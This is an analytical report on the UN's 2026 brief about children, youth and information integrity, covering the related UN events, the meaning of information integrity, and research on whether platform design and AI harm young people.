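# The 2026 UN brief on children, youth and information integrity, and its case that AI rules lag behind the risks

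## What the UN published and what was said around it

The United Nations Department of Global Communications published the issue brief *Children, Youth and Information Integrity* on 10 August 2026. In it, the department warns that protections for young people online are not keeping pace with artificial intelligence (AI) and urges governments and companies to deal with the risks before harmful practices become established. Information integrity is the UN's term for an information environment that is accurate, reliable, plural and respectful of human rights.

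The department is the UN's public information arm and runs the UN's news service and its information centres around the world. It turned 80 in 2026, and Letisha Lunin congratulated it on Britain's behalf in *The United Kingdom remains steadfast in its commitment to media freedom*. The fullest account of the brief is UN News' *UN calls for urgent action to protect children from online information risks*. Another is *UN warns of growing risks facing children and youth in digital ecosystem*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Both come from the department's own outlets, so they are good evidence of what the department wants to say but not an independent check on whether it is right.

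The brief is advisory. Member states did not negotiate it or vote on it, and a company breaks no law by ignoring it. The information integrity team at the UN Department of Global Communications writes the series, which began with *From Principles to Practice* (2025). That brief set out the team's vocabulary and a method of research, risk assessment and response. The stated aim of the series is to turn the UN Global Principles for Information Integrity, recommendations that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in June 2024, into practical steps.

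The second brief was the UN Department of Global Communications' *Advertising, Artificial Intelligence and the Global Information Crisis* (2026). Global Issues' *AI in advertising risks fuelling misinformation crisis, UN warns* (2026) reports that the department launched it on 29 April with the Conscious Advertising Network, a British body of more than 200 members. Two passages in it anticipate the third brief, the August document on children and youth. The first, under the heading "The governance gap", criticises regulation of AI in advertising for not keeping up with adoption. The second, a short paragraph on children, calls the implications for them particularly serious and points to AI-made sexual images of minors and to algorithms that steer users towards content about suicide.

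According to UN News, the department suggests that states make laws, technology companies protect child safety, advertisers prioritize children's rights, news media serve young audiences, and researchers close gaps in knowledge, especially in the Global South. A third summary, *UN calls for stronger safeguards for children* from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives more detail. The department wants governments to require safety by design, which means building protections into a product and its default settings before release. It wants companies to set privacy and safety high by default and to let independent researchers study platform data in ways that protect users' privacy.

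Of the five groups, only states can make any of this mandatory. The others need their own reasons to go along, as the department recognized in April when it told advertisers that information integrity was "essential for commercial success".

### July and August 2026

The brief came out during a series of UN events about young people and AI. They are easy to mistake for a single initiative, partly because UN reports on one event quote from another.

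Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all 193 member states, in Geneva on 6 July. He asked countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems (the most capable AI models) and common methods of evaluating their risks, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He argued that nobody gives a child a medicine without proof that it is safe, and that "We test every toy", yet AI reached children before anyone had asked what it would do to them. He therefore called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test systems with children in mind before release, refuse to generate sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help.

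Signing and keeping a pledge are both voluntary, and the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, in *Гутерреш закликав розробити глобальні правила для ШІ* (2026), relayed a Reuters report that the two days were for discussing principles and that a second meeting would follow in New York in 2027.

Two coalitions also spoke out in Geneva that week, though neither wrote the August brief. Euronews' *Profit over safety* (2026) reports that on 6 July a campaign group accused AI companies of putting profit before safety. The next day governments, UN agencies, technology companies and child welfare experts launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (Global Issues, *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age*, 2026).

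Five weeks later came the brief. Farhan Haq, Guterres's deputy spokesperson, announced it on Monday 10 August, in the United Nations' *Noon briefing by Farhan Haq, Deputy Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026). Haq linked it to the pledge, saying that the brief came at a significant moment after Guterres's call. UN News went further and put quotations from the Geneva speech into its report on the brief. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the pledge is one of the brief's proposals. It is Guterres's proposal, from July. (UNRIC dates publication to the eve of International Youth Day, which falls on 12 August; it was two days before.)

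Youth Day brought two more items. One was Guterres's annual message, *On International Youth Day, Secretary-General Calls for Greater Role of Young People*. In it, he named economic uncertainty, digital inclusion and climate change as the hardest problems facing young people, and asked for digital literacy and a larger role for them in decisions. The message doesn't mention AI or regulation, so anyone who cites it as a call for AI rules has confused it with the Geneva speech.

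The other was a Youth and AI Summit at UN headquarters in New York, where about 600 young people met and delegates presented a *Youth-led Declaration on AI Policy and Governance*. The headline of the UN's own story, published by Global Issues as *Youth advocates gather in New York to launch new AI standards* (2026), is about standards rather than the declaration. The story describes no launch of standards, though in it ambassadors and UN officials say that young people must help shape future ones.

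The word "standards" most likely comes from a speech by Stan Smith, the Bahamian ambassador, in the United Nations' *Youth and AI Summit, in commemoration of International Youth Day 2026* (2026). Smith told the delegates that no coherent standards existed anywhere in the market, and asked them to work out their own and offer them alongside the declaration they hoped to finish that day. He was therefore describing standards the delegates had yet to write, and the document they presented was the declaration.

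CADE's *Youth delegates present AI governance declaration at the UN* states that neither the UN nor its member states have adopted the declaration. The International Organization of Youth organised the summit, and the Bahamian mission sponsored it. JURIST's *UN youth advocates convene to discuss AI policies* overstates the declaration's role by saying it directs the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in 2024. UN News wrote that the declaration would "inform" such work. The full text was still forthcoming when IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, covered the summit.

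UN officials kept raising the subject through the autumn. On 22 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told a high-level meeting in New York that children are often the last people anyone asks about AI, as Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026) reports. On 23 November, more than four months after Geneva, Guterres urged member states at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

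### Lagging and failing

In the UN accounts, the department warns that AI is moving faster than the response to it, not that AI regulation fails children. UN News reports that AI is "outpacing" efforts to respond and that the window for writing children's rights into AI rules is closing. CADE describes safety measures as "not keeping pace". Guterres said in July that companies were deploying the technology faster than anyone could keep up.

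All of this language describes rules as slow rather than failed. The claim that rules lag is easier to prove, because it requires only evidence that products reached children first. Proving that a rule failed would require a case in which it applied and a child was harmed anyway. Describing the rules as lagging also leaves open whether those now arriving will work, while saying that they fail would prejudge the question.

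In the April brief, the UN Department of Global Communications wrote that platforms "frequently fail" to moderate illegal content or content that breaks their own policies. The campaigners in the July Euronews headline were also talking about companies. The UN criticizes rule-makers less strongly, for being slow.

### The terms and the treaty

International law defines a child as a person under 18. In UN statistics, youth are people aged 15 to 24, and the United Nations' *International Youth Day* puts their number at nearly 1.3 billion. The two groups overlap only from 15 to 17. The best-known number in the coverage comes from the United Nations' *Child and Youth Safety Online*, which reports that 82 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 used the internet in 2025. This shows that youth are highly connected, but arguments about children need other data, because the figure excludes everyone under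 15 and seven of the ten years it covers are adult ages.

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user is shown, such as the next video in a feed. Generative AI makes new text, images, music and video. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, and current ones run on generative AI. A companion chatbot is one that its maker presents as a friend, partner or confidant. A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI.

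AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, oversight bodies and voluntary commitments that constrain how people build and use AI. The term can mislead because it includes both statutes with fines and pledges without them, so readers may learn very little from a statement such as "AI governance is growing".

The Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1989, underlies all of these texts. Unlike an issue brief or a pledge, it binds the states that ratified it. UN News, in its July story on the Global Issues site, calls it the most widely ratified human rights treaty. Every UN member state has ratified it except the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

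The Convention was written before the web existed, so *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* (2021) explains how it applies to digital life. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the body of independent experts that monitors the treaty, issued the comment after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. A general comment is the committee's interpretation of what the treaty requires. Governments and courts give these interpretations weight, but the binding text is the Convention.

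The committee asks states to look at every digital question through four principles:

- no child should face discrimination, which includes exclusion from digital technology as well as unfair treatment through it;
- the best interests of the child are a primary consideration in how anyone regulates, designs or runs digital services;
- states must protect children's life, survival and development;
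- children's views deserve due weight when governments make policy and when companies develop products.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that companies should respect children's rights and that states have an obligation to make sure they do. It adds that a company can contribute to violence against children through the way it designs and operates a service, even if it commits no harmful act itself. The committee also wants states to require child rights impact assessments (studies of how a law or decision would affect children's rights) and to encourage businesses to carry them out too.

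The general comment, published in March 2021, some twenty months before ChatGPT, lists artificial intelligence as part of the digital environment. So at least the states that had ratified the Convention already had a general duty to protect children from harmful digital products, including AI, before the current products existed. The rules may still lag in a narrower sense, because states may lack specific requirements for chatbots or image generators and an authority with the power to enforce them.

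### The argument in five steps

The UN summaries present the brief's case as a set of themes. This report reconstructs the reasoning that connects them, and the numbering and order below are not the department's.

1. **Young people are unusually exposed.** They are online more than the rest of the population, and their habits, identities and relationships are still forming.
2. **The harms come from design and business models.** Companies make money from attention and personal data, and they build products to maximise engagement and spending.
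3. **AI adds to the harms.** It brings synthetic content, recommender systems that outsiders cannot easily understand, chatbots that influence where young people get their information, and new means of exploitation.
4. **Rules lag behind.** Companies and users are adopting AI faster than governments and others are responding to it.
5. **Governments must therefore write rules now, and the rules must both protect young people and include them.**

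The second step is the most important. In the United Nations briefing, Haq said the brief's "central argument" was that the harms are not accidental and stem from business models and design choices. AI comes up afterwards, as something that makes an existing problem worse. Much of the case would still hold without the points about AI, though headlines about AI make that easy to miss.

The scope of the second step is less clear. UN News gives examples that fit it well: algorithms that keep young users hooked, loot boxes (random rewards that players pay for inside a game), hidden advertising, and dark patterns (interfaces designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make). But the same article also lists the harassment and surveillance of young activists, whose persecutors have motives of their own. A platform's design may help or hinder them, but it is hardly the whole cause.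 CADE more carefully links *some* of the risks to how companies design and finance platforms. That claim is much easier to defend, but it supports a narrower conclusion, since changing the business model would then remove only some of the harm.

The first step combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that young people spend more of their lives online. UN News reports that in low-income countries they are online at nearly twice the rate of everyone else, although the UN's page on child safety notes that the worldwide gap between the young and the rest has been slowly narrowing. The other is that a given product affects a 13-year-old more than a 40-year-old, which connection figures can neither confirm nor refute. UNRIC bases this second claim on the critical skills that children and adolescents are still developing.

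The second and third steps also overlap. Recommender systems are a form of AI, and the UN Department of Global Communications said in April that it was using "AI" to cover recommender systems, chatbots and generative tools, without going into their technical differences. That is reasonable in a paper about advertising, but in an argument that AI makes platform harms worse, it risks counting the feed as both the original problem and the thing that aggravates it. Generative AI is the new element since about 2022, and the third step is strongest when it focuses on that.

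The fourth step in the argument is that AI rules are developing more slowly than the risks, which may well be truer of some countries and products than others. This doesn't mean that governments have done nothing. UNRIC notes that several have introduced new measures on children's online safety, with age-based limits on social media among the most debated proposals.

The case for acting now also assumes that delay causes losses that later action cannot recover. The department makes this point by describing a closing window and urging action before harmful practices become established. This is plausible for products whose makers come to depend on the revenue from a particular design. But a rule written early can target the wrong thing. The department seems aware of this, since it warns against relying on one of the quickest measures available. It cautions that age restrictions and age verification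 alone are unlikely to protect children adequately, and may create privacy risks or cut some off from education and support. Age verification is one kind of age assurance, the general name for methods of establishing a user's age, whether by documents, estimation or inference from behaviour.

The demand to include young people does not follow from the first four steps, since someone could accept them all and conclude that adults should write strict rules without consulting children. It rests instead on the Convention, which gives children the right to a say in matters that affect them, and on the department's observation that young people are also creators, journalists and organisers who know these products first-hand. Charlotte Scaddan, the UN's senior adviser on information integrity, told UN News that protecting them and including them "are not competing goals". That is sound as a statement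 of rights, but the two can conflict in practice, as when a safety measure shuts a 15-year-old activist out of the platform where the organising happens.

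## What information integrity means

The UN now uses "information integrity" to describe a whole information environment rather than a single piece of information, such as a post. In *From Principles to Practice*, the UN Department of Global Communications defined it as an information ecosystem in which "reliable and accurate information is available to all", so that people can take part in public life, make informed decisions and exercise their rights. The ecosystem includes everyone who shapes what people learn, from governments and technology companies to individuals.

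In an earlier UN policy brief, *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), Guterres defined the term more narrowly, as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information", and named disinformation, misinformation and hate speech as threats to it. A reader could apply that definition to a headline or a search result by checking whether it was true. Guterres wanted the brief to lead to a code of conduct for governments and platforms. According to the UN's background page, a worldwide consultation followed and led to the Global Principles of June 2024.

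By then the meaning had changed, and the United Nations described information integrity in the Principles as a plural information space that advances human rights, peace and sustainability. This is closer to a list of hopes than a definition, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it to assess a video feed. The department's 2025 wording is better because it restores accuracy and reliability and explains what the information is for. It also adds restrictions on press freedom to the list of threats, so a government that closes newspapers now counts as a threat to information integrity.

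The department also defined an information risk as anything that undermines the integrity of an information environment and thereby degrades decision-making, social trust and cohesion, or the public's access to evidence-based information. The first half of this definition is circular, so its meaning depends on the harms listed in the second half.

### The five principles and what they ask for children

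UNRIC presents the five Global Principles as the UN's response to the risks facing young people. The UN grouped its 2024 recommendations by who should act, not by principle, so matching recommendations to principles takes some judgement.

- Societal trust and resilience means that people have grounds to trust their sources and that societies can withstand manipulation. For children, the United Nations asks companies to build in safety from the design stage, set up special complaints channels, and use age verification and parental controls.
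- Healthy incentives means changing what companies earn money from. The United Nations asks companies to look for business models that do not rely on targeted advertising, and asks advertisers to respect children's rights.
- Public empowerment means giving people control over what they see and the skills to judge it. States should teach digital and media literacy from an early age, including how companies use personal data, and support parents and teachers. Companies should write terms and policies that children can understand.
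- Independent, free and pluralistic media means that people can choose among reliable news sources whose journalists work safely. For children, this requires journalism that they can follow and want to read.
- Transparency and research means that outsiders can study how platforms work. The United Nations asks companies to commission independent audits that cover the effects on children's rights, and to publish the results.

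The August brief adds most on journalism. When Guterres launched the Principles, he said they would help give young people honest and trustworthy information, according to Global Issues' *Algorithms should not control what people see, UN chief says* (2024). Yet the 2024 recommendations to news media, which cover topics such as fact-checking, ethics and working conditions, do not mention children. CADE reports that the department has now filled that gap by calling for investment in youth-focused journalism. Media literacy depends partly on such journalism, because teaching a 13-year-old to check a claim against a reliable source is of little use if no reliable source covers the subject in a language the child reads.

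Evidence on literacy teaching is also weaker than its popularity suggests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), an expert body the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found that existing AI literacy courses focus on technical skills and that researchers have not evaluated them well enough. The panel warns that such teaching should complement, not replace, developers' responsibility for their products.

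### Neighbouring terms

In its 2023 brief, the United Nations used "disinformation" for falsehoods spread to deceive and do harm, and "misinformation" for falsehoods passed on in good faith. Hate speech attacks people for who they are, such as their religion or ethnicity, and need not be false. Governments have not agreed on any of these definitions. Even within the UN system, UNESCO, the education and culture agency, applies "disinformation" to harmful false content whatever the motive.

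All three words describe messages, while information integrity describes the conditions in which people receive them. Those conditions can worsen even when nobody has said anything false, such as when a town's only newspaper closes.

Platforms moderate content by removing, labelling or demoting particular posts. This is one way to protect information integrity, but the UN's recommendations also cover things that don't involve decisions about posts, such as advertising records and researchers' access to data.

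Child online safety is the concept closest to information integrity. It covers any harm that reaches a child through a device, including grooming by a stranger in a private chat, where the accuracy of information is hardly the issue. The August brief overlaps with child online safety because, according to UN News, the department counts AI-facilitated exploitation among the risks it discusses.

### Three categories of risk

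The department sorts information risks by what makes them possible, and it uses the same three categories in the August brief, as UNRIC reports.

Technology-enabled risks come from the misuse of digital tools, or from products whose makers did too little to make them safe. For example, a student might use an image app to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate. Access and distribution risks limit what information reaches people, because of biased algorithms, poor internet connections or the decline of independent journalism. A 15-year-old in a town without a newspaper, whose feed shows mostly entertainment, may never come across reporting on the local schools. Content-based risks come from the message itself, such as a disinformation campaign against a teenage climate activist.

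The UN Department of Global Communications separates the categories because different risks need different remedies, but one incident can fall under all of them. Suppose the activist's opponents use an app to make a deepfake, and a platform's recommender system then shows it to thousands of people. The app, the platform and the people who posted the video all contributed. The categories are a useful checklist of places to intervene, though they don't show where to start.

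### Four hard cases

Suppose a pupil posts, accurately, that a named classmate has an eating disorder. The post is true, so it is neither misinformation nor disinformation, and the 2023 definition provides no basis for objecting to it. The department's 2025 text covers this case better, because it includes people's ability to use information spaces "safely, with privacy and freedom" and lists harassment of individuals as a content-based risk. But the post is wrong because it violates the classmate's privacy, and a school or platform could conclude this from its ordinary rules on privacy and bullying, without using the concept of information integrity.

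A satirical deepfake fits neither 2023 definition, because its maker knows it is false but is not trying to fool anyone. *Digital misinformation/disinformation and children*, an article for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, nonetheless places satire and parody on the same range as dangerous conspiracy theories (Vosloo, 2026). This makes some sense for children. A nine-year-old may miss the joke, and so may many adults once someone reposts the clip without its caption. In the Global Principles, the United Nations asks companies to label AI-generated content clearly, and accepts restrictions on expression only where they are necessary and proportionate. Under these principles, a platform should try a label before removal, because a label does less damage to satire.

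The concept of information integrity is most useful when a chatbot gives a teenager a wrong health answer. No person wrote the answer, so nobody meant to deceive the teenager or passed on the error in good faith. There is also no public post for a moderator to remove or a stranger to correct. But the answer may well lead to a bad decision, which is enough to make it a risk under the 2025 definition.

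According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, and users often take confident wording as a sign of reliability. AI performs much worse in some languages than in others. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". The United Nations asks AI companies to let independent researchers audit their models and to publish data on "hallucinations", its term for content that looks factual but is entirely made up.

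Loot boxes are the hardest to fit in, because they need not involve any false information. A company could publish the exact odds of every prize and still take a child's pocket money. Loot boxes count as an information risk only if "decision-making" in the 2025 definition covers purchases inside a game, and a reading that broad would include almost any manipulative sales technique. The department, quoted by UN News, says such practices together "normalise pervasive commercial surveillance and manipulative design" while people are young. This is a reasonable worry about business models, but consumer protection and gambling regulators already have more precise concepts for it, such as disclosed odds and spending limits.

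The term can therefore cover all four cases, with some stretching for the loot box, but it helps decide only the deepfake and chatbot cases. Its breadth is useful for bringing people together. For example, researchers who study gambling-like games and those who study disinformation may need the same kinds of platform data, and a shared term can help them ask for it jointly. The term is much less useful to an official deciding what to do about one product.

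The UN Department of Global Communications' 2025 guide includes a scale that rates an incident from very low to high according to its source, spread and impact. A high rating requires influential actors with clear malicious intent and rapid spread across platforms. The department offers the scale as an example for disinformation campaigns, and it is sensible for those, but the chatbot's answer has no malicious author and only one reader. No matter how ill the teenager became, the answer would rate very low on source and spread.

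### Who decides what is accurate

Any standard of accuracy needs someone to apply it, and governments and large platforms have the most power to do so. Both have their own interests in what the public believes, so some critics see information integrity as a threat to free expression. The technology site The Sociable makes a hostile version of this argument in *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* (2026), accusing "unelected globalists" of wanting the same influence over narratives that big technology companies have.

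The UN itself has supplied evidence for the objection that "information integrity" can serve as an excuse for censorship. In the 2023 brief, Guterres wrote that many states and political figures had used supposed concerns over information integrity "as a pretext to restrict access to information" and to target journalists and opponents. The UN noted that states had adopted or considered at least 70 laws on digital platforms in four years, and that some were so broad that they silenced speech protected by international law. So governments were already abusing the term a year before the UN put it in the title of its Global Principles. Linking it to children could make the abuse easier, since few politicians want to be seen voting against child protection.

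The UN's main reply is that human rights law limits any restriction on speech. A restriction must rest on a law precise enough for people to tell lawful speech from unlawful. It must serve one of the purposes listed in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, such as protecting public health or the rights of others, and it must limit expression as little as possible. In the Principles, the UN repeats these tests in substance and tells states not to shut down the internet or spread disinformation themselves. The rules are sound, but the abuses Guterres described took place even though 173 states had joined the Covenant by February 2023.

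In *The UN Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024), the digital rights group Global Partners Digital regretted that the UN had dropped the 2023 proposal's separate principle on respect for human rights and instead spread the subject through the final document. It also feared that a voluntary text without follow-up would prove "well-meaning but ultimately toothless". Such a text gives censors no new legal powers, but they may still use its language to make censorship sound respectable.

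Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, concedes a good deal to the critics in *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026). He calls a broad UN regime for policing truth "neither desirable nor realistic" and argues that the UN should build standards and bring coalitions together. He wrote the policy brief for United Nations University, which published it a week before the August brief.

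Chesterman argues that when officials cannot see how platforms spread material, they use crude tools such as vague "fake news" laws, emergency takedowns and shutdowns, and that letting vetted researchers examine the systems would reduce this pressure to censor. Chesterman proposes a model UN protocol that sets out who may see which platform data and under what safeguards, with an independent review whenever a company refuses, and suggests three pilot projects within five years. Privacy law complicates this because it can hide manipulators' work from researchers, even though it also restricts the profiling that manipulators rely on.

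This answers the fear that the UN will police truth better than it answers the fear that national governments will. Some governments censor because they understand too little about a platform, but others censor despite understanding it very well. Chesterman recognises this second group and wants the UN human rights office to issue guidance on the limits of national rules, but that also depends on governments being willing to listen. Chesterman would also have the Department of Global Communications, the UN's publicity arm, lead the operational coordination of this work across the UN, which would not reassure critics who suspect that information integrity is a cover for the UN's own messaging.

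Most of what the UN asks for on behalf of children would stand even if the objection were right. Complaints channels, audits and labels do not require an official to rule on what is true. Judging a health answer to be wrong does require a ruling, but it would concern a company's product rather than a citizen's opinion, and medicine has established ways to tell an error from an unresolved dispute. The objection is strongest for political content, including the disinformation aimed at young activists, because the officials who judge a claim may also be its targets.

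### AI and shared facts

The United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 1 July. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and its findings are not official UN positions. The report describes three ways in which AI can damage a society's hold on shared facts. Epistemic erosion is the gradual loss of the collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The liar's dividend is the advantage wrongdoers gain because the existence of deepfakes makes real evidence easier to deny. Synthetic consensus is AI-generated content on a scale large enough to simulate public agreement that does not exist. Counting false posts is not enough, because the damage from the liar's dividend is that people stop believing something true.

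The panel cites research in which post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training on large amounts of data, made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting raised persuasiveness by up to another 27 per cent. Between 15 and 40 per cent of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation, yet false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. In the laboratory, one such model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The panel concludes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", because it depends on developers' choices. This supports the department's claim that online harms are not accidental.

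The evidence is thinner outside the laboratory. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, which is few for that many countries, though they may have missed some. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after digital interference, but the panel notes that the role of platform amplification is still disputed.

The panel also admits that the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on a whole society "remains poorly understood". Yet in other passages it writes as though the erosion of shared reality were well under way. The evidence supports only its more careful statement, that AI *can* erode shared reality. The panel gives no separate persuasion figures for children, so these results cannot show whether AI persuades a 13-year-old more easily than an adult. It plans a separate brief on AI and child safety.

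A study across 37 countries found that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. The panel suggests that state control of the media might be shaping the models through their training data. If so, a government could influence what teenagers in other countries read without censoring anyone there.

The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, but the panel calls a move from content moderation to system architecture the "most urgent governance shift". This would mean regulating how systems target people and amplify content, as well as what they produce. Chesterman likewise sees the deeper problem in data, incentives and infrastructure.

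Participants in the Information Integrity Solutions Dialogue treated the concept as settled and discussed how to put it into practice. Brazil, the UN Secretariat, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO hosted the event in New York during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, according to Global Issues' *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (2 October 2026). The UN is still developing the main new project, a Global Information Integrity Exchange through which researchers, officials and practitioners will share research, tools and training materials. This is close to the standards-and-coalitions role that Chesterman recommends, but it lacks a protocol for access to platform data. Participants also called for a conference with the African Union and stronger protection for people who defend information integrity.

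The children's rights coalition launched in Geneva in July presented more detailed plans for children at a different meeting that week, in a roadmap covering areas such as safety by design and age assurance. Global Issues reports that participants at the dialogue itself cited the UN's climate information initiative as a model and said many of its approaches could also serve child online safety. Some probably could, such as projects that teach people to assess information. But climate campaigners are defending established science, while a loot box or an overly affectionate chatbot can harm a child even when no facts are in dispute.

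## Whether the harm comes from how platforms are designed and paid for

The department blames business models and design choices for online harm to young people. This combines three claims: platforms have features that hold attention or encourage spending, those features make young people spend more time or money than they otherwise would, and the extra use harms them. Hardly anyone disputes that the features exist, and experiments on adults show that some of them increase use. The main dispute, among scientists and in court, is over whether the extra use causes harm.

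### How attention becomes money

Instagram and YouTube are free for most users because advertisers pay to reach them. In April, the department devoted a brief in the United Nations' *Strengthening Information Integrity* (2026) series to this arrangement, which it calls the attention economy. It put worldwide advertising spending at about $1.14 trillion in 2025. Advertising brings in three quarters of Google's revenue and nearly all the revenue of Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. The longer people look at the screen, the more advertisements these companies can show them.

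A platform therefore records what its users do, such as which videos they finish and where they stop scrolling. Advertisers use this record to choose whom to target. Engineers use it to train a recommender system, which predicts how a particular user will respond to a particular post. A simple version multiplies each predicted response by a weight that the company chooses, and adds up the results:

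score = (a × chance of a like) + (b × chance of a comment) + (c × expected seconds of viewing)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Suppose the system predicts that a 14-year-old will watch a clip about extreme dieting for 40 seconds and a clip about football for 25. If the score depends mostly on viewing time, the dieting clip comes first, whether she watches it out of interest or distress. A company can include other factors in the score, such as survey answers about whether a post was worth the time, but then it has to decide how much viewing time it will give up.

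Designers tune the interface in a similar way. They show different versions of a screen to different groups of users, compare how long each group stays, and usually keep the version that holds users longer. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped, and notifications bring back people who have left.

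The United Nations overstates companies' intent when it writes that their algorithms are "designed to amplify" emotional and polarizing content. Companies generally design the algorithms to increase engagement, and the algorithms promote such content because people engage with it. So a platform can promote upsetting material without anyone at the company wanting that result. If managers saw this happening and kept engagement as the target, the harm would not be accidental, but it would be closer to negligence than to intent.

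### Dark patterns, loot boxes and disguised advertising

Some dark patterns lead people to buy things by accident. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, would pay $245 million over such designs. Players could buy an item by pressing a button next to the one for previewing it, and for a time children could buy the game's currency without a parent's approval. Others rely on friendship. Snapchat keeps a streak of how many days in a row two friends have exchanged pictures, and a child who skips a day ends it for both of them.

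A child pays for a loot box before seeing the prize. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1 per cent chance of containing the item the child wants. Getting the item will take 100 boxes on average, or $200, but a child who buys 100 boxes has a 37 per cent chance of still not having it (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Many adults would find that surprising, and a ten-year-old is even less likely to work it out from the published odds. Games also often sell boxes for their own currency, which makes the price in dollars harder to see.

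Disguised advertising works by delaying or preventing a child's scepticism. In *Children's Rights and Digital Marketing*, a report for UNICEF, Rau and Galea Baron (2026) describe advergames (games built to promote a product), advertisements that resemble the content around them, and influencers whose recommendations seem like advice from a friend. An advergame can also collect data on how a child plays and use it to influence what the child buys. Rau and Galea Baron warn that children can be influenced by an advertisement even when they recognise it, so a label solves only part of the problem.

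Rau and Galea Baron based their account on a review of regulations and industry guidance, interviews with 22 people and two surveys with 46 responses. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what marketers do, but they can't show how much more children spend as a result.

### Whether the features increase use and spending

The best evidence on recommender systems comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users, with more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram. Over three months, those with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, about a fifth less on Facebook, so the ranking itself kept people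 there longer. However, all the participants were adults, and the researchers could run the experiment only because Meta cooperated.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered 1,963 American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value. On a neutral screen, 11 per cent accepted, compared with 26 per cent when the offer used mild dark patterns and 42 per cent when it used aggressive ones, which made people click through several screens to refuse. Children probably wouldn't resist these designs better than adults, though the size of the effect could well differ.

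The loot box evidence is weaker because it consists mostly of correlations. Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021) pooled studies and found a correlation of about 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling. Loot boxes may lead people into gambling problems, or people who already have such problems may buy more boxes. In the second case, the boxes would still take money from people who are bad at stopping, but would not have caused their gambling problems.

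At a trial in Los Angeles this year, lawyers showed jurors a Meta document that read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew it had them, but they don't show what effect autoplay or any other single feature had, because children who get around an age limit to join an app are probably keener on it to begin with.

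Tools for limiting use are also part of a platform's design. In a later trial, state lawyers accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting "Take a Break" reminders although few teenagers used them, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. A reminder that teenagers must turn on does little to counter autoplay that is on by default, which supports the department's call for protective defaults.

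### Whether the extra use harms young people

Across whole populations, the correlation between technology use and unhappiness is small. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Scientific American reports that young people who use social media moderately score higher on well-being than those who use none.

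A correlation also doesn't show what caused what. A teenager may go online because she is lonely, and a family crisis may cause both low mood and long hours on the phone. Meta and Google relied on this kind of uncertainty in Los Angeles, where they insisted there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems, Michigan Public reports.

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,876 American children from age nine or ten, which helps show whether social media use or depressive symptoms came first. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use a year later. This is evidence that reverse causation is not the whole explanation. However, the associations were small (0.07 and 0.09), and another change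 in a child's life, such as a new school, could still have caused both.

Experiments deal with this problem better. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But many of the experiments were small and short, and pooling them doesn't make up for those weaknesses.

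The largest experiment came out a year later. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to stop using one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and compared them with people who stopped for only one week. About 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users took part. Those who gave up Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who gave up Instagram by 0.04. The Instagram improvement came mainly from women under 25, one of the groups people worry about most, though that finding is exploratory.

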